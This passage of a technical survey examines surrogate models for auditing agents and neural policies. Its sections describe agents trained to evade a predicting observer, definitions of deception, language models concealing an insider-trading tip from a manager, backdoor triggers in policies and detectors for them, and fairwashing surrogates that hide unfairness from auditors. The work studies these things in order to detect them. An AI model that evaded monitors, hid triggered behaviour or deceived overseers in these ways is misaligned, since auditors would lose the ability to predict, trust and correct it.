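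In such a test, fitness could change for reasons unrelated to the agent's decisions. If developers rename a tool, the old machine has no arrow for the new name, so fitness drops even though the agent decides as before. If a tool keeps its name but starts deleting records instead of archiving them, and the agent continues to use it, fitness stays at 1.000 while the consequences become much worse. A completely new tool creates a coverage gap because the log has no examples of when the agent would use it.

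The browser experiments come closer to a real test because the agents worked in both settings. A classifier trained on one harness fell to near chance on another, although training on both restored an average F1 of 0.74 to 0.81. Performance also dropped when only the questions changed and the website and harness stayed the same. On one set of Wikipedia questions, the average F1 was 0.75 when the classifier had trained on that set and 0.41 when it had trained on the other. The F1 for Qwen3.5-27B fell from 0.97 to 0.02.

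Lugoloobi and colleagues also changed the instructions to prescribe a fixed browsing procedure on a shopping task. This more than halved the classifier's score, and retraining restored it. These classifiers are not surrogates, because they predict which model is acting rather than what it will do next. But if a model's habits change this much between two sets of questions, a surrogate fitted to traces from one set may describe the model poorly on the other.

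### Letting a language model choose the labels

These finite-state machines depend entirely on their labels, which Cho and colleagues define by hand for each dataset. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) have a language model define them instead. They applied their method to an agent that looks for security weaknesses, using 20 runs on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable Linux machines.

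The language model first reads the runs and proposes categories for the agent's actions and for the output it receives. It then merges categories that mean the same thing. Next, it goes through each run again and labels the action and the output at each step. The output label records how useful the output was and which part of the system it concerned. An automata-learning algorithm then turns the labelled runs into a finite-state machine with a probability on each transition.

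Labeling each action together with its result separates cases that an action label alone would merge, such as a command that reveals a weakness and the same command when it reveals nothing. A reader can then see how the agent responds to each result. The categories also adapt to the task without anyone writing rules. But comparing two agents would require a shared set of categories, because otherwise the machines might differ only because the labels do.

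Automatic labelling also adds a second opaque model to the process. In the ATLAS experiments, DeepSeek V4 Flash both acted as the agent and labelled the traces. If it misinterpreted some output while acting, it might make the same error while labelling, and the mistake would then appear in the finite-state machine as a sensible step.

### Agreement on answers and agreement on reasons

A surrogate for a language model can also be another language model. Outsiders can't inspect the internals of a closed model, so they may study an open one instead and hope the findings carry over. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. In the main test, each model read a passage and answered a true-or-false question about it.

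For a question x, they measured two quantities:

ℓ(x) = log P(true) − log P(false)

Δℓ(x, i) = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without sentence i)

The sign of ℓ gives the model's answer and its size gives the model's confidence. Δℓ shows how much sentence i contributed, so it indicates the model's reasons, at least in the sense of which evidence affected the answer. Across pairs of models, the median squared correlation (r²) was 0.72 for answers (ℓ) and 0.45 for reasons (Δℓ). Removing single words instead of sentences gave a median of only 0.17 for reasons.

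Agreement on answers therefore overstated agreement on reasons, but part of the gap comes from mixing true and false questions. Suppose two models both have an average ℓ of 3 when the correct answer is "true" and −3 when it is "false". Around those averages, each model's ℓ varies with a variance of 1, and the variations are unrelated. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the covariance is 9 and each variance is 10, so

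r² = (9/10)² = 0.81

The models' confidence is unrelated within each kind of question, even though they seem to agree closely. Δℓ does not have this problem, because subtracting one ℓ from another cancels the average.

When Chlenski and colleagues separated the questions by correct answer, the gap almost disappeared. The median was 0.50 for answers and 0.43 for reasons on true questions, and 0.41 for answers and 0.43 for reasons on false ones. On questions that both models got right, the order reversed. The median was 0.21 for answers and 0.56 for reasons on true questions, and 0.20 for answers and 0.51 for reasons on false ones. This last comparison includes only values of ℓ with the same sign, which leaves less variation in confidence to correlate. The results do not show that two models with the same correct answer usually have different reasons.

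Steps with only one sensible action could inflate agreement on agent logs in the same way, because any two competent agents would take that action, just as two competent models agree on an easy question. Measuring agreement separately at steps where competent agents choose differently would better show whether a surrogate captures a particular agent.

An open model can still sometimes be informative about a closed one. Qwen 2.5-14B was used as a stand-in for GPT-4o to identify the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o. On the one-third of questions where one sentence gave the strongest support to the answer, Qwen was right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for counting shared words and 29% for chance. On the other questions, it was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not predict when it would be right about GPT-4o's reasons.

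Similar internals were also an unreliable guide. The open models' attention patterns agreed closely (median r² of about 0.9) but explained less than 1% of the typical variation in another model's reasons. All of these tests used questions with a fixed set of answers, so they do not show how well one agent can stand in for another over a long task.

### Finding disagreements by asking the network

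The machines built from agent logs are passive, since they depend on whatever the agent happened to do. An older method chooses its own examples. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, studied recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and then accept or reject it. They used L*, an algorithm that learns a finite-state machine by asking two kinds of question:

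- Does the network accept this string?
- Does this machine match the network on every string? If not, what is a counterexample?

Running the network shows whether it accepts a given string. Checking exactly whether the machine proposed by L* matches the network on every string is probably infeasible, so Weiss and colleagues approximate the check with a second machine, made by grouping the network's internal states. When the two machines classify a string differently, the method runs the network on it to find out which machine is wrong. If the L* machine is wrong, the string becomes a counterexample that L* uses to improve it. If the second machine is wrong, its groups are too coarse, and the method splits one. Every counterexample is therefore a string that the L* machine misclassifies, but failing to find one does not prove that the machine matches the network.

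One test used strings of letters and brackets, which the networks should accept only if every bracket has a partner. The networks had classified all of their roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. The machines extracted with this search handled brackets nested eight deep, while those extracted by searching with random strings handled only two or three levels. The search also found an unbalanced string that one of the networks wrongly accepted.

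A second network was trained to recognise simple e-mail addresses and reached 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The search soon found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign, while random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

The search produced seven counterexamples for the e-mail network. The network was wrong in three of them, and the proposed machine was wrong in the other four. As with the toy Pong tree, the disagreement alone did not show which model was wrong, but here the definition of a valid address did.

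The machine extracted from the e-mail network was a very poor surrogate. Its last complete version had 134 states and matched the network on the training strings little better than chance. It still helped the researchers find real errors that the network made despite its perfect test score.

L* would be harder to apply to a language-model agent because the algorithm does not tolerate noise, and an agent may act differently in two runs with the same history. Each query would also require setting up a history and running the agent from it, perhaps several times. A less ambitious approach would be to find histories where the finite-state machine's prediction is uncertain, restore them in a test environment and record what the agent does next.

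## Agents trained to be hard for a surrogate to predict

In *Surrogate-Augmented Deception in Reinforcement Learning (SAD-RL)*, Shymanski, Nivison and Sen (2026) trained agents to be hard to imitate, which was not a goal for the agents described so far. Their agents earned reward for succeeding at a game and lost reward when a small decision tree predicted their actions well. The researchers had competitive settings in mind, such as computer security, where an attacker can plan around a program that always responds to an attack in the same way.

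They call the resulting behaviour deception. Their measurements suggest that the agents became harder to predict without simply becoming random, but don't suggest that the agents gave anyone a false belief.

### Two games and a small tree

In the first game, an agent starts in the corner of a grid and has 100 steps to reach a randomly placed goal. An observer that does not know the goal's location has a 15% chance of placing an obstacle at each step. The observer places obstacles randomly at first and later tries to block the directions the agent has used most. In the second game, a minnow has to reach the opposite wall of an arena while a shark chases it. The minnow's actions are continuous.

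After each episode, the researchers fitted a tree to some of the agent's states and actions from that episode and measured its accuracy, A, on others. The trees had a maximum depth of 3 in the grid game and 7 in the shark game, where a prediction counted as correct if no part of the action was off by more than 0.5. The agent's deception score was

deception = 1 − A

A weight λ between 0 and 1 set how much the penalty counted relative to the task. The researchers trained nine grid agents with different values of λ. The agents most often both reached the goal and evaded the tree when λ was near 0.8, and began to lose effectiveness at λ = 1. The researchers also trained four minnows, with λ at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and tested each saved version in 300 episodes. The minnow with λ = 0.5 had the best balance of winning and being hard to predict. In both games, the highest penalties led to erratic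 play and less success.

These results appear mostly in plots. They are better evidence for the general trade-off than for the exact location of the best penalty, because there was only one grid agent for each λ and training runs can differ by chance. The grid results also come from training episodes, in which agents still make some random moves to explore, and those moves lower the tree's accuracy whatever the penalty.

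### Checking for randomness

The easiest way to defeat a tree is to act at random. If an agent picks each of four moves with equal probability, no tree can expect to predict more than 25% of them, so the agent's expected deception score is 0.75. Shymanski and colleagues therefore compared the score with the entropy of the agent's actions. For a list of actions with probabilities p(a), entropy is

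H = −Σ p(a) · log p(a)

It is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely.

Among episodes with the same λ, the rank correlation between entropy and the deception score stayed below 0.17 in absolute value. It was about 0.50 when all episodes were pooled, but fell to 0.017 after controlling for λ. This suggests that the pooled correlation came from differences between agents, much as mixing true and false questions inflated the agreement between language models.

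These correlations alone can't rule out randomness as the reason the agents are harder to predict. Suppose the penalty makes an agent more random, and the randomness makes it harder to predict. Comparing only episodes with the same λ would hide this effect, because it removes the differences in randomness that the penalty caused.

The researchers also addressed this problem directly by adding random noise to the actions of the minnow trained without a penalty until its average entropy matched that of the minnow with λ = 0.5. The noise did not make it comparably hard to predict. This is the best evidence that the penalty did more than add noise, but the paper gives no figures for this check, so the noise might have accounted for most of the difference in predictability or hardly any of it.

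Even if noise explains none of the gap, the tree may fail because the policy is too complex for it. Suppose a grid agent moves up when an even number of its four neighbouring cells are blocked, and left when an odd number are. This rule is simple and involves no randomness, but a tree of depth 3 can check only three of the cells before making a prediction, and the move always depends on the fourth. If all 16 combinations of blocked and open cells are equally common, the tree is right half the time and the agent's deception score is 0.5. A tree of depth 4 can predict every move, which lowers the score to 0 even though the agent's policy is the same.

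Having too little data can also raise the score. An agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps gives the tree fewer than 20 training examples. The score therefore combines the effects of noise, underfitting, coverage gaps and any behavior the agent has learned that misleads the tree.

### What counts as deception

There is no settled definition of deception in this field. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, cite a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39% of which gave no formal definition at all. Most definitions do require a false belief, however. The most precise one comes from Ward and colleagues (2023), and Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it. An agent S deceives a target T about a proposition if:

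1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. S does not believe the proposition.

These definitions of belief and intention are based on behaviour, so they can apply to a program without any claim about its inner life. T believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false. S intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing its policy. The test is whether S would be willing to choose a different policy if the outcome were guaranteed.

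Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game. S is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S either defends or retreats, and T then decides whether to attack. T wants to attack only if S is weak. S gets 2 points for not being attacked, plus 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

S does best by always defending, and T's best response is to attack only if S retreats. When S is weak, it earns 2 points by defending and 1 by retreating. T holds back as if S were strong, but would attack if it knew S was weak, so T has a false belief. If T were certain not to attack, a weak S would retreat and earn 3 points. A weak S therefore defends to prevent the attack, and all three conditions hold.

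A tree with no splits can predict this policy perfectly, because S always defends. The policy's deception score is therefore 0, although it deceives T in every game where S is weak. The agent that counts blocked cells scores 0.5 but need not deceive anyone, so the score can also be too high.

In *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) also distinguish unpredictability from deception. They treat randomising as unpredictable but not deceptive in itself. They measure the value of deception by a "deception bonus", which is the payoff from the best sequence of actions minus the payoff from the best fixed mixture of actions that a player could announce in advance.

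One of their games works like matching pennies. In each round, the opponent either tries to match the player's choice of heads or tails, with one point at stake, or sits out for a tiny gain. It assumes the player's next choice will follow the frequencies of past choices. The player alternates, starting with tails. In the first round, the opponent guesses heads and loses. After that, whenever tails is one ahead, the opponent guesses tails and loses because the player shows heads. Whenever the counts are level, it sits out.

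Over 100 rounds, the player wins 51 points and loses none. No announced mixture can earn more than 0, so the deception bonus for this sequence is at least 51. A tree that checks the player's last choice could predict every later one, but the opponent looks only at the totals.

Other accounts relax parts of Ward's definition. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, does not require intent, but it still requires that a signal lead the receiver to a false belief and to actions that benefit the system. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues, 2025) studies observers who try to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. It distinguishes leading the observer to infer any wrong goal, to infer a particular wrong goal, or to consider the real goal and a false one equally likely. In the last case the observer is as much uncertain as mistaken,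 so the boundary between uncertainty and false belief is not always sharp. The accuracy of a tree that predicts single moves doesn't measure any of the three, because they all concern what the observer concludes about the agent's goal.

### Evidence that would show deception in these games

The minnow with λ = 0.5 swam briefly towards the shark, then curved away and slipped past along the edge. Shymanski and colleagues compare this to baiting a predator. The shark always turns directly towards the minnow's current position. It would do the same if it knew where the minnow was going, so by Ward's test it has no identifiable belief about the minnow's plans. It also can't be wrong about the minnow's position, because it observes it. The minnow therefore can't be deceiving the shark about its route, though it may be exploiting the shark's fixed rule.

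Training favoured policies on which the tree made mistakes, but mistakes alone don't show that the minnow deceived the tree. The tree might be confident of the wrong action, or it might have almost no basis for choosing one. Suppose the minnow went left in half of the training examples in one leaf of the tree and up in the other half. The tree has to pick one and will often be wrong, but its data don't support a belief in either. If the minnow went left in 95% of the examples and then usually went up, one could reasonably say that the data had misled the tree.

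The share of errors that fall in nearly pure leaves would distinguish these cases, but accuracy does not. If the researchers split each episode at random, confident errors should also be uncommon, because the tree is trained and tested on the same mixture of behaviour.

The observer in the grid game is a more plausible target, since it uses the agent's past directions to decide where to place obstacles. An agent could move right several times, draw obstacles to the right and then go down to the goal. Three further observations would support calling this deception:

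- The observer places its obstacles elsewhere when it knows the agent's next moves. This would show that it had acted on a false belief.
- An agent trained with obstacles that don't depend on its moves no longer makes the detour. This would suggest that the original agent made the detour in order to influence the observer.
- The agent succeeds more often than any policy it could have announced in advance, which would be a positive deception bonus.

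Shymanski and colleagues report none of these.

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) runs a test of the first kind on language models. He starts with a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the program trades and then denies doing so, but nothing in it aims to mislead anyone. He proposes testing whether the preference for a false answer depends on what the recipient already knows.

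In Shkolnikov's experiment, a simulated trader had received a secret tip and had to answer a manager's question about it. The models' preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma 4 26B and 13 points higher for Qwen 3.6 27B when the manager did not already know about it. These differences fell to 8 points and 1 point when he phrased the question negatively. This is evidence that the chance to mislead affected the answer, but it does not show where the strategy came from. Shkolnikov notes that it could have come from the prompt or the training data.

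The grid and shark agents would need a different version of this test because their observations don't include what the observer knows. Researchers could train new agents against an informed observer and check whether the supposed bait disappears.

### An observer that keeps refitting its tree

In SAD-RL, the opponents follow fixed rules and never use the tree's predictions. *SARL* (Shymanski and Sen, 2026) tested grid agents against an observer that tries to block the move its tree predicts. The observer refits this tree, which has depth 4, every ten episodes using the agent's latest 500 steps. Each test lasted 1,000 episodes.

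The weight λ now runs from −1 to 1. Negative values penalise predictability, as SAD-RL did, and positive values reward it. The table shows averages over five training runs for the last 100 episodes of training and of testing.

| λ | Reached goal in training | Tree's accuracy in training | Reached goal in test | Tree's accuracy in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 56.6% | 41.9% | 12.6% | 77.0% |
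| −0.8 | 94.0% | 42.8% | 21.2% | 76.9% |
| −0.5 | 97.8% | 46.8% | 27.8% | 70.3% |
| 0 | 98.8% | 46.2% | 18.0% | 80.6% |
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 45.6% | 24.2% | 72.7% |
| 0.8 | 45.0% | 45.5% | 9.2% | 78.3% |
| 1.0 | 6.6% | 45.5% | 0.8% | 83.9% |

The agents' robustness did not increase steadily with the penalty. Success in the test rose from 18.0% with no penalty (λ = 0) to 27.8% at λ = −0.5, then fell to 12.6% at λ = −1. Agents given a mild reward for being predictable also did better than those trained at λ = 0.

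The evidence for these intermediate peaks is weak, because results varied a lot between runs and the confidence intervals overlap. The advantage is about twice its standard error at λ = −0.5 and only about 1.3 times its standard error at λ = 0.5.

The loss of task reward explains the poor results at the extremes more simply than exploitation does. Shymanski and Sen point out that this reward shrinks as λ moves away from zero and disappears at −1 and 1. At λ = 1, the agents reached the goal in only 6.6% of training episodes, so their 0.8% rate in the test does not show that predictability made competent agents fail.

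The tree's accuracy in training was a poor guide to how well an agent coped with the observer. Among the four settings where agents learned the task well, from λ = −0.8 to 0.5, the tree was least accurate in training at −0.8, yet agents at −0.5 and 0.5 did better in the test. The refitted tree's accuracy in the test was a better guide, since agents in these four settings reached the goal more often when it was lower. This pattern is tentative because it rests on four averages with large spreads, but it makes sense that the observer does more damage when its current tree predicts the agent correctly.

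Accuracy still doesn't measure where the surrogate's predictions are correct. Shymanski and Sen note that blocking one move at a narrow passage near the goal can matter more than blocking many moves in open space. As in VIPER, the consequences of each mistake matter as well as the number of mistakes.

Most of the resistance to prediction disappeared in the test. At λ = −1, the tree's accuracy rose from 41.9% in training to 77.0%, 3.6 points below its accuracy on the neutral agents. Shymanski and Sen partly attribute the lower training accuracy to the agents' random exploration and changing policies. In the test, the agents followed fixed policies, always taking the action they rated highest, and the observer could keep collecting data. The study has no baseline showing how much accuracy would rise against any fixed policy.

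In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar decline with a measure closer to belief. Their observer saw the first 40% to 60% of an agent's path and assigned probabilities to five possible goals. After each episode it learned the true goal and updated its model. An agent with a largely fixed misleading route did well at first, but over 400 episodes the observer learned to recognise the route. The observer assigned a lower probability to the true goal when an agent kept changing its routes, though that agent's paths were slightly longer.

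This measure can help separate confusion from deception. With five possible goals, a confused observer gives each one a probability of 0.2, while an observer with a false belief might give the true goal 0.05 and a false one 0.8.

### Predictability depends on the observer and the data

Shymanski and Sen conclude that predictability is a "relational quantity". They define it as action agreement averaged over the states the policy visits. The surrogate depends on its model class and the data used to fit it, so the same policy can have many predictability values. For example, the neutral agents, which were not trained to evade prediction, would have an average deception score of 0.54 in training and 0.19 in the test under SAD-RL's formula, with trees of the same depth. Features also matter, since the drone networks were much easier to predict once the trees had better ones.

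Shymanski and Sen repeated the experiment with trees of depth 2, 4 and 8 to see whether their result depended on tree size, using nine values of λ and three training runs for each. Success was highest at intermediate values of λ at all three depths. With shallow trees, agents trained to be unpredictable did better than those trained to be predictable, and the reverse was true with deep trees. They tested only decision trees, so a neural network or a random forest (a large set of trees that vote) might give different results.

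*SARL* also gives a reason to be careful with entropy as a measure of predictability. With one training run per setting, the agent rewarded most strongly for being predictable had the highest entropy, 1.37 out of a maximum of about 1.39 for four actions. Shymanski and Sen calculated entropy by converting the agent's ratings of the four actions into probabilities, but in the test the agent always took the highest-rated action. An agent with nearly equal ratings would therefore have high entropy but still act deterministically.

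*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) provides a general way to describe this dependence on the observer. It starts with a predictive family, the set of models that an observer may use, and defines the usable information in X about Y as

usable information = (lowest average loss without X) − (lowest average loss with X)

where each minimum runs over the models in the family, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct outcome. For the agent that counts blocked cells, the four cells contain no usable information about its move if the family consists of trees of depth 3. For trees of depth 4 they contain one bit, enough to determine the move completely. Only the observer has changed.

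Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the output of a strong pseudorandom generator looks random to any observer with realistic computing time, unless the observer has the seed, the secret number that started the generator. Without the seed, no practical surrogate could predict the moves of an agent that chose them with such a generator, but an observer who had the seed and knew the agent's rule could predict every move.

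## Concealed behaviour that a faithful surrogate can miss

In SAD-RL, the tree's low accuracy at least showed that it could not predict the agent. An auditor gets no such warning if a surrogate matches its teacher in every test but the teacher behaves differently under a condition the tests never include.

Suppose the condition holds in one state per million, and the surrogate is wrong in all of those states. This lowers its agreement by at most 0.0001 percentage points. The probability that a sample of n random states contains at least one of them is

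1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

For n = 100,000, this probability is about 9.5%. Reaching 95% takes about three million states. Even if the sample contains such a state, it adds only one mismatch to the roughly 1,000 that a surrogate with 99% agreement already has in a sample of 100,000. VIPER's weights don't solve the problem, because they apply only to states in its data.

The calculation also assumes that the states are independent. If the condition lasts for a whole episode, 100,000 cart-pole states from 500-step episodes amount to only 200 independent draws. If one episode in a million meets the condition, the chance of seeing it is 0.02%. Someone who knows the condition may also be able to trigger it at will, so its rarity in the record is weak evidence of how often it will occur in use.

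### Policies with planted triggers

A backdoor is a concealed behaviour that someone deliberately put into a model. The policy acts normally until a trigger appears, such as a pattern on the screen or a sequence of moves by an opponent, and then switches to harmful actions. The network does not need to intend the concealment, because the person who planted the trigger does.

An imitator can perform like its teacher on ordinary inputs and still lack the teacher's hidden behaviour. *TMT* (2026) studies policies that turn camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements. It trained a student from each of three compromised policies to give the teacher's normal action whether or not the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the students' success rates were within 2.2 percentage points of their teachers'. With it, the teachers completed at most 0.4% of their tasks and the students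 at least 92.2%. This removal was deliberate and required the trigger, but a tree fitted only to ordinary states could omit the hidden behaviour by accident.

A trigger can lie within the normal range of states. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) studied such triggers in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*. In their grid world, an agent has to get past a line of lava to reach a goal. The compromised agent walks into the lava when extra lava squares form a cross with the main line. Over 1,000 episodes without the cross, this agent and a normal one both succeeded about 95% of the time.

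Vyas and colleagues also tested an existing defence that learns how clean screens vary and removes anything that doesn't fit that pattern before the policy receives the observation. In the game Breakout, it removed a trigger consisting of a white square in the corner of the screen, but not one consisting of a missing tile in the wall of blocks, because missing tiles fit the normal pattern. A surrogate could likewise have a coverage gap for the missing-tile trigger even if its features can represent it.

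### Detecting a trigger

Vyas and colleagues had more success with the network's internal activations. They measured each neuron's usual range over 10,000 episodes without triggers. Their detector flags an episode when too many activations fall outside those ranges. With the 2nd and 98th percentiles as limits, the best version caught 92% of triggered episodes and wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary ones.

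That version was the best of 720 combinations of limits and thresholds, and choosing it required triggered episodes, which a real defender would not have. Showing the lava cross to the normal agent would be a useful control. If that agent's activations also left their usual ranges, the detector would be responding to an unusual room rather than to a hidden behaviour.

*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) detects triggers without access to the network's internals. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, to 20,000 ordinary episodes. It then scores each new pair of state and action by its uncertainty, which grows with distance from the recorded data. The average AUROC was 0.856 on three Atari games in which the trigger was a patch on the screen, and 0.859 on four two-player games in which it was a sequence of moves by the opponent.

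Against a newer kind of backdoor, the detector caught 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, but it also flagged about 10% of ordinary steps, or about 20 false alarms in an ordinary 200-step episode. Detection became much worse when the researchers added strong random noise to the states. The score measures how unfamiliar a step is, which can have causes other than a backdoor. The score could still be useful alongside a surrogate because it indicates where the surrogate lacks data, although it doesn't predict what the teacher will do there.

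Malicious actions are especially hard to tell from unfamiliar ones when the task changes. *TMT* fitted its detector to normal runs of three robot tasks and tested it on seven others. The detector checks how the policy represents its input and how that representation changes from one layer to the next.

| Effect of the trigger | Triggered runs detected | False alarms in normal runs |
|---|---|---|
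| The task fails | 100% | 0.6% |
| The robot pursues another goal | 83.4% | 8.6% |
| The gripper opens | 73.6% | 0% |

In the second row, each movement can look normal, and only the goal is wrong. Deep SVDD, an older method for finding anomalies, flagged 42.9% of both the triggered and the normal runs in this test, so its alarms did not distinguish between them. When it was fitted on normal runs from all the tasks, it flagged 61.8% of triggered runs and 4.0% of normal ones. Much of its poor performance therefore came from the new tasks.

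The detector in *TMT* has two parts. One part chooses which layers to monitor only after the system has caught a triggered run on a familiar task. The other does not need such a run, but it detected just 15.2% of the gripper triggers on new tasks.

These detectors work only once the trigger appears. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, report that a backdoor also leaves traces in a policy's action probabilities when the trigger is absent. They compare the probability p of each action with its mean μ and standard deviation σ in clean runs:

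drift = ½ · Σ ((p − μ)/σ)²

Suppose a clean cart-pole policy pushes left with an average probability of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.02, while a compromised one pushes left with a probability of 0.89. Both usually push left, so a surrogate that always predicts the likelier action appears to match both. But the compromised policy's probabilities of left and right are each three standard deviations from the clean policy's means, which gives a drift of 9. Comparing probabilities can therefore reveal a difference that comparing only the likeliest actions would miss.

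The direction of the drift varied, with backdoors making the scores more spread out in Breakout but more concentrated in a two-player wrestling game. An ordinary policy from a second training run might also differ from the clean reference, so drift alone is weak evidence of a backdoor.

An auditor can search for a trigger before deployment rather than wait for it to appear by chance. Suppose the trigger is one particular sequence of ten opponent moves, each chosen from four options. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 such sequences, so a random opponent would produce the right one about once in a million attempts. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) searches for the opponent moves that reduce the agent's return the most. This can be much faster than random play if part of the sequence already lowers the return, but if the return doesn't change until the tenth move, the search has little to guide it.

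The method counts any sequence that leads to a low return as a trigger, so it may find an ordinary weakness instead of a hidden behaviour. It would also miss a hidden behaviour that does not lower the return. An auditor with a surrogate could search for inputs on which the surrogate and the teacher disagree, much as Weiss and colleagues searched for strings that a finite-state machine misclassified.

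### Misleading surrogates in fairness audits

In an audit, the surrogate itself may be misleading, whereas a backdoor is hidden in the teacher and the surrogate may be an honest attempt to describe that teacher. People can make both models and explanations look innocuous to an auditor. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) gave its name to the practice of creating a false impression that a model is fair. The models in this research are classifiers that make decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. The surrogates are trees, rule lists and linear models, and fidelity is again the share of matching outputs.

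In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that misleading surrogates usually remain faithful on people they were not fitted to. They examined linear surrogates that appeared at most half as unfair as the models the surrogates imitated. Fidelity still exceeded 96% on marketing data, 92% on income data, 90% on credit data and 81% on data about re-offending. Fidelity and apparent fairness were similar on a new group of people.

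The surrogates also transferred to other models. One agreed with a neural network on 95% of the income data and with three other kinds of model on 93% to 95%, so its high fidelity was not enough to identify the model it was supposed to describe.

### Comparing errors between groups

This example shows how the problem can go undetected even when fidelity is high. A model approves 300 of 500 loan applicants in group A and 200 of 500 in group B. Two surrogates each disagree with the model on 40 applicants in each group, so both have 92% fidelity overall and within each group. Each cell gives the figure for group A, then for group B.

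| | Honest surrogate | Misleading surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals changed to refusals | 20, 20 | 35, 5 |
| Refusals changed to approvals | 20, 20 | 5, 35 |
| Surrogate's approval rate | 60%, 40% | 54%, 46% |
| Share of the model's approvals it reproduces | 93.3%, 90.0% | 88.3%, 97.5% |
| Share of the model's refusals it changes to approvals | 10.0%, 6.7% | 2.5%, 11.7% |

The misleading surrogate shrinks the gap in approval rates from 20 points to 8 by making most of its mistakes in opposite directions in the two groups. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, designed a test that detects this. For each group, it calculates the rates in the last two rows and their complements, which gives four rates per group. It then measures how much the groups differ:

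divergence = Σ a · log(a/b)

where a is a rate in group A, b is the same rate in group B, and the sum runs over the four rates. In this example, the divergence is 0.015 for the honest surrogate and 0.15 for the misleading one. The auditor needs only the model's past decisions and the ability to query the surrogate. In one of their experiments, trees that showed half the original gap between groups had about four times the original divergence.

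Some disparity is inevitable in any imperfect surrogate of an unfair model. Let T be the share of the model's approvals that the surrogate reproduces and F the share of refusals that it changes to approvals, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. If the model approves a share p of a group, the surrogate approves

T·p + F·(1 − p) = F + (T − F)·p

Subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's gives

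surrogate's gap = (T − F) · model's gap

With T = 0.95 and F = 0.05, a 20-point gap in the model becomes an 18-point gap in the surrogate. A surrogate with equal error rates in both groups therefore makes the model look slightly fairer than it is, even if nobody intended this.

Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that every surrogate of an unfair model understates the gap, but this follows only if the surrogate's error rates are equal across groups. The honest surrogate in the table keeps the full 20-point gap and has slightly unequal error rates. An imperfect surrogate must either change the gap or have unequal error rates, so a small amount of either is not evidence of manipulation.

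The auditor therefore has to choose how much divergence to allow. In one test on the re-offending data, the original model had a gap of 0.214 between groups. A surrogate with no gap could pass when the divergence limit was 0.2, and when the limit was 0.1, the smallest gap that could pass was 0.107. The stricter limit still let a dishonest company hide half of the gap, but a limit that is too strict would reject honest surrogates.

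An auditor of a policy could make the same comparison between kinds of state, much as the study of communicating drones sorted its disagreements by situation, but only if the auditor knows which kinds to compare. An auditor who doesn't know what the trigger is can't pick out the states that contain it.

### Models that respond differently to test inputs

Sometimes the audited model treats test inputs differently from real ones, which misleads the auditor. Many of the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP use, like some of the edited Atari screens, don't resemble any real case. A model that can detect them could apply a harmless rule to them and a different rule to real people.

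Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, detect this by comparing each answer with the model's answers to the most similar real cases. If d₁ is the typical distance to neighbours with the same answer and d₂ the typical distance to neighbours with a different one, the score is

d₂ / (d₁ + d₂)

A test input scores 0.25 if it is at a distance of 3 from cases with the same answer and 1 from cases with the opposite answer. If altered copies score much lower overall than real cases, the model may be processing them differently.

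On three datasets about crime and credit, the method separated all the manipulated models from the unmanipulated ones. With SHAP, the difference between real cases and altered copies was at most 0.00 for unmanipulated models and at least 0.12 for manipulated ones. With LIME, the highest value for an unmanipulated model was 0.11 and the lowest for a manipulated one was 0.12, so a slightly different threshold would have produced an error. LIME's copies are further from the real data, which makes even an unmanipulated model look manipulated. When Carmichael and Scheirer discarded the suspicious copies, the explanations again showed that a model for predicting re-offending relied on race.

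*Mitigating fairwashing using Two-Source Audits* (2023) proposes checking a model's answers against a second source that the auditor trusts. For a policy, that source could be a log of its actions in real use.

### Choosing among equally faithful surrogates

A company can also mislead an auditor by choosing the most flattering of several equally faithful surrogates. Suppose two decision trees each match a delivery robot's policy in 97% of states, but only one has a branch showing that the robot speeds past pedestrians when it is late. The other has a branch for how the robot turns corners instead. If the company publishes only the second tree, it can report the tree's fidelity truthfully and still omit the speeding.

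Aïvodji and colleagues suggest measuring how much room there is for such a choice by calculating the range of unfairness among all surrogates of one class that reach a given fidelity. The wider the range, the more it matters which surrogate the company publishes, and the less we can judge fairness from high fidelity alone. For linear surrogates of a neural network, the range was wider on the income data than on the re-offending data. For a policy, the same calculation could replace unfairness with how often each surrogate predicts a dangerous action.

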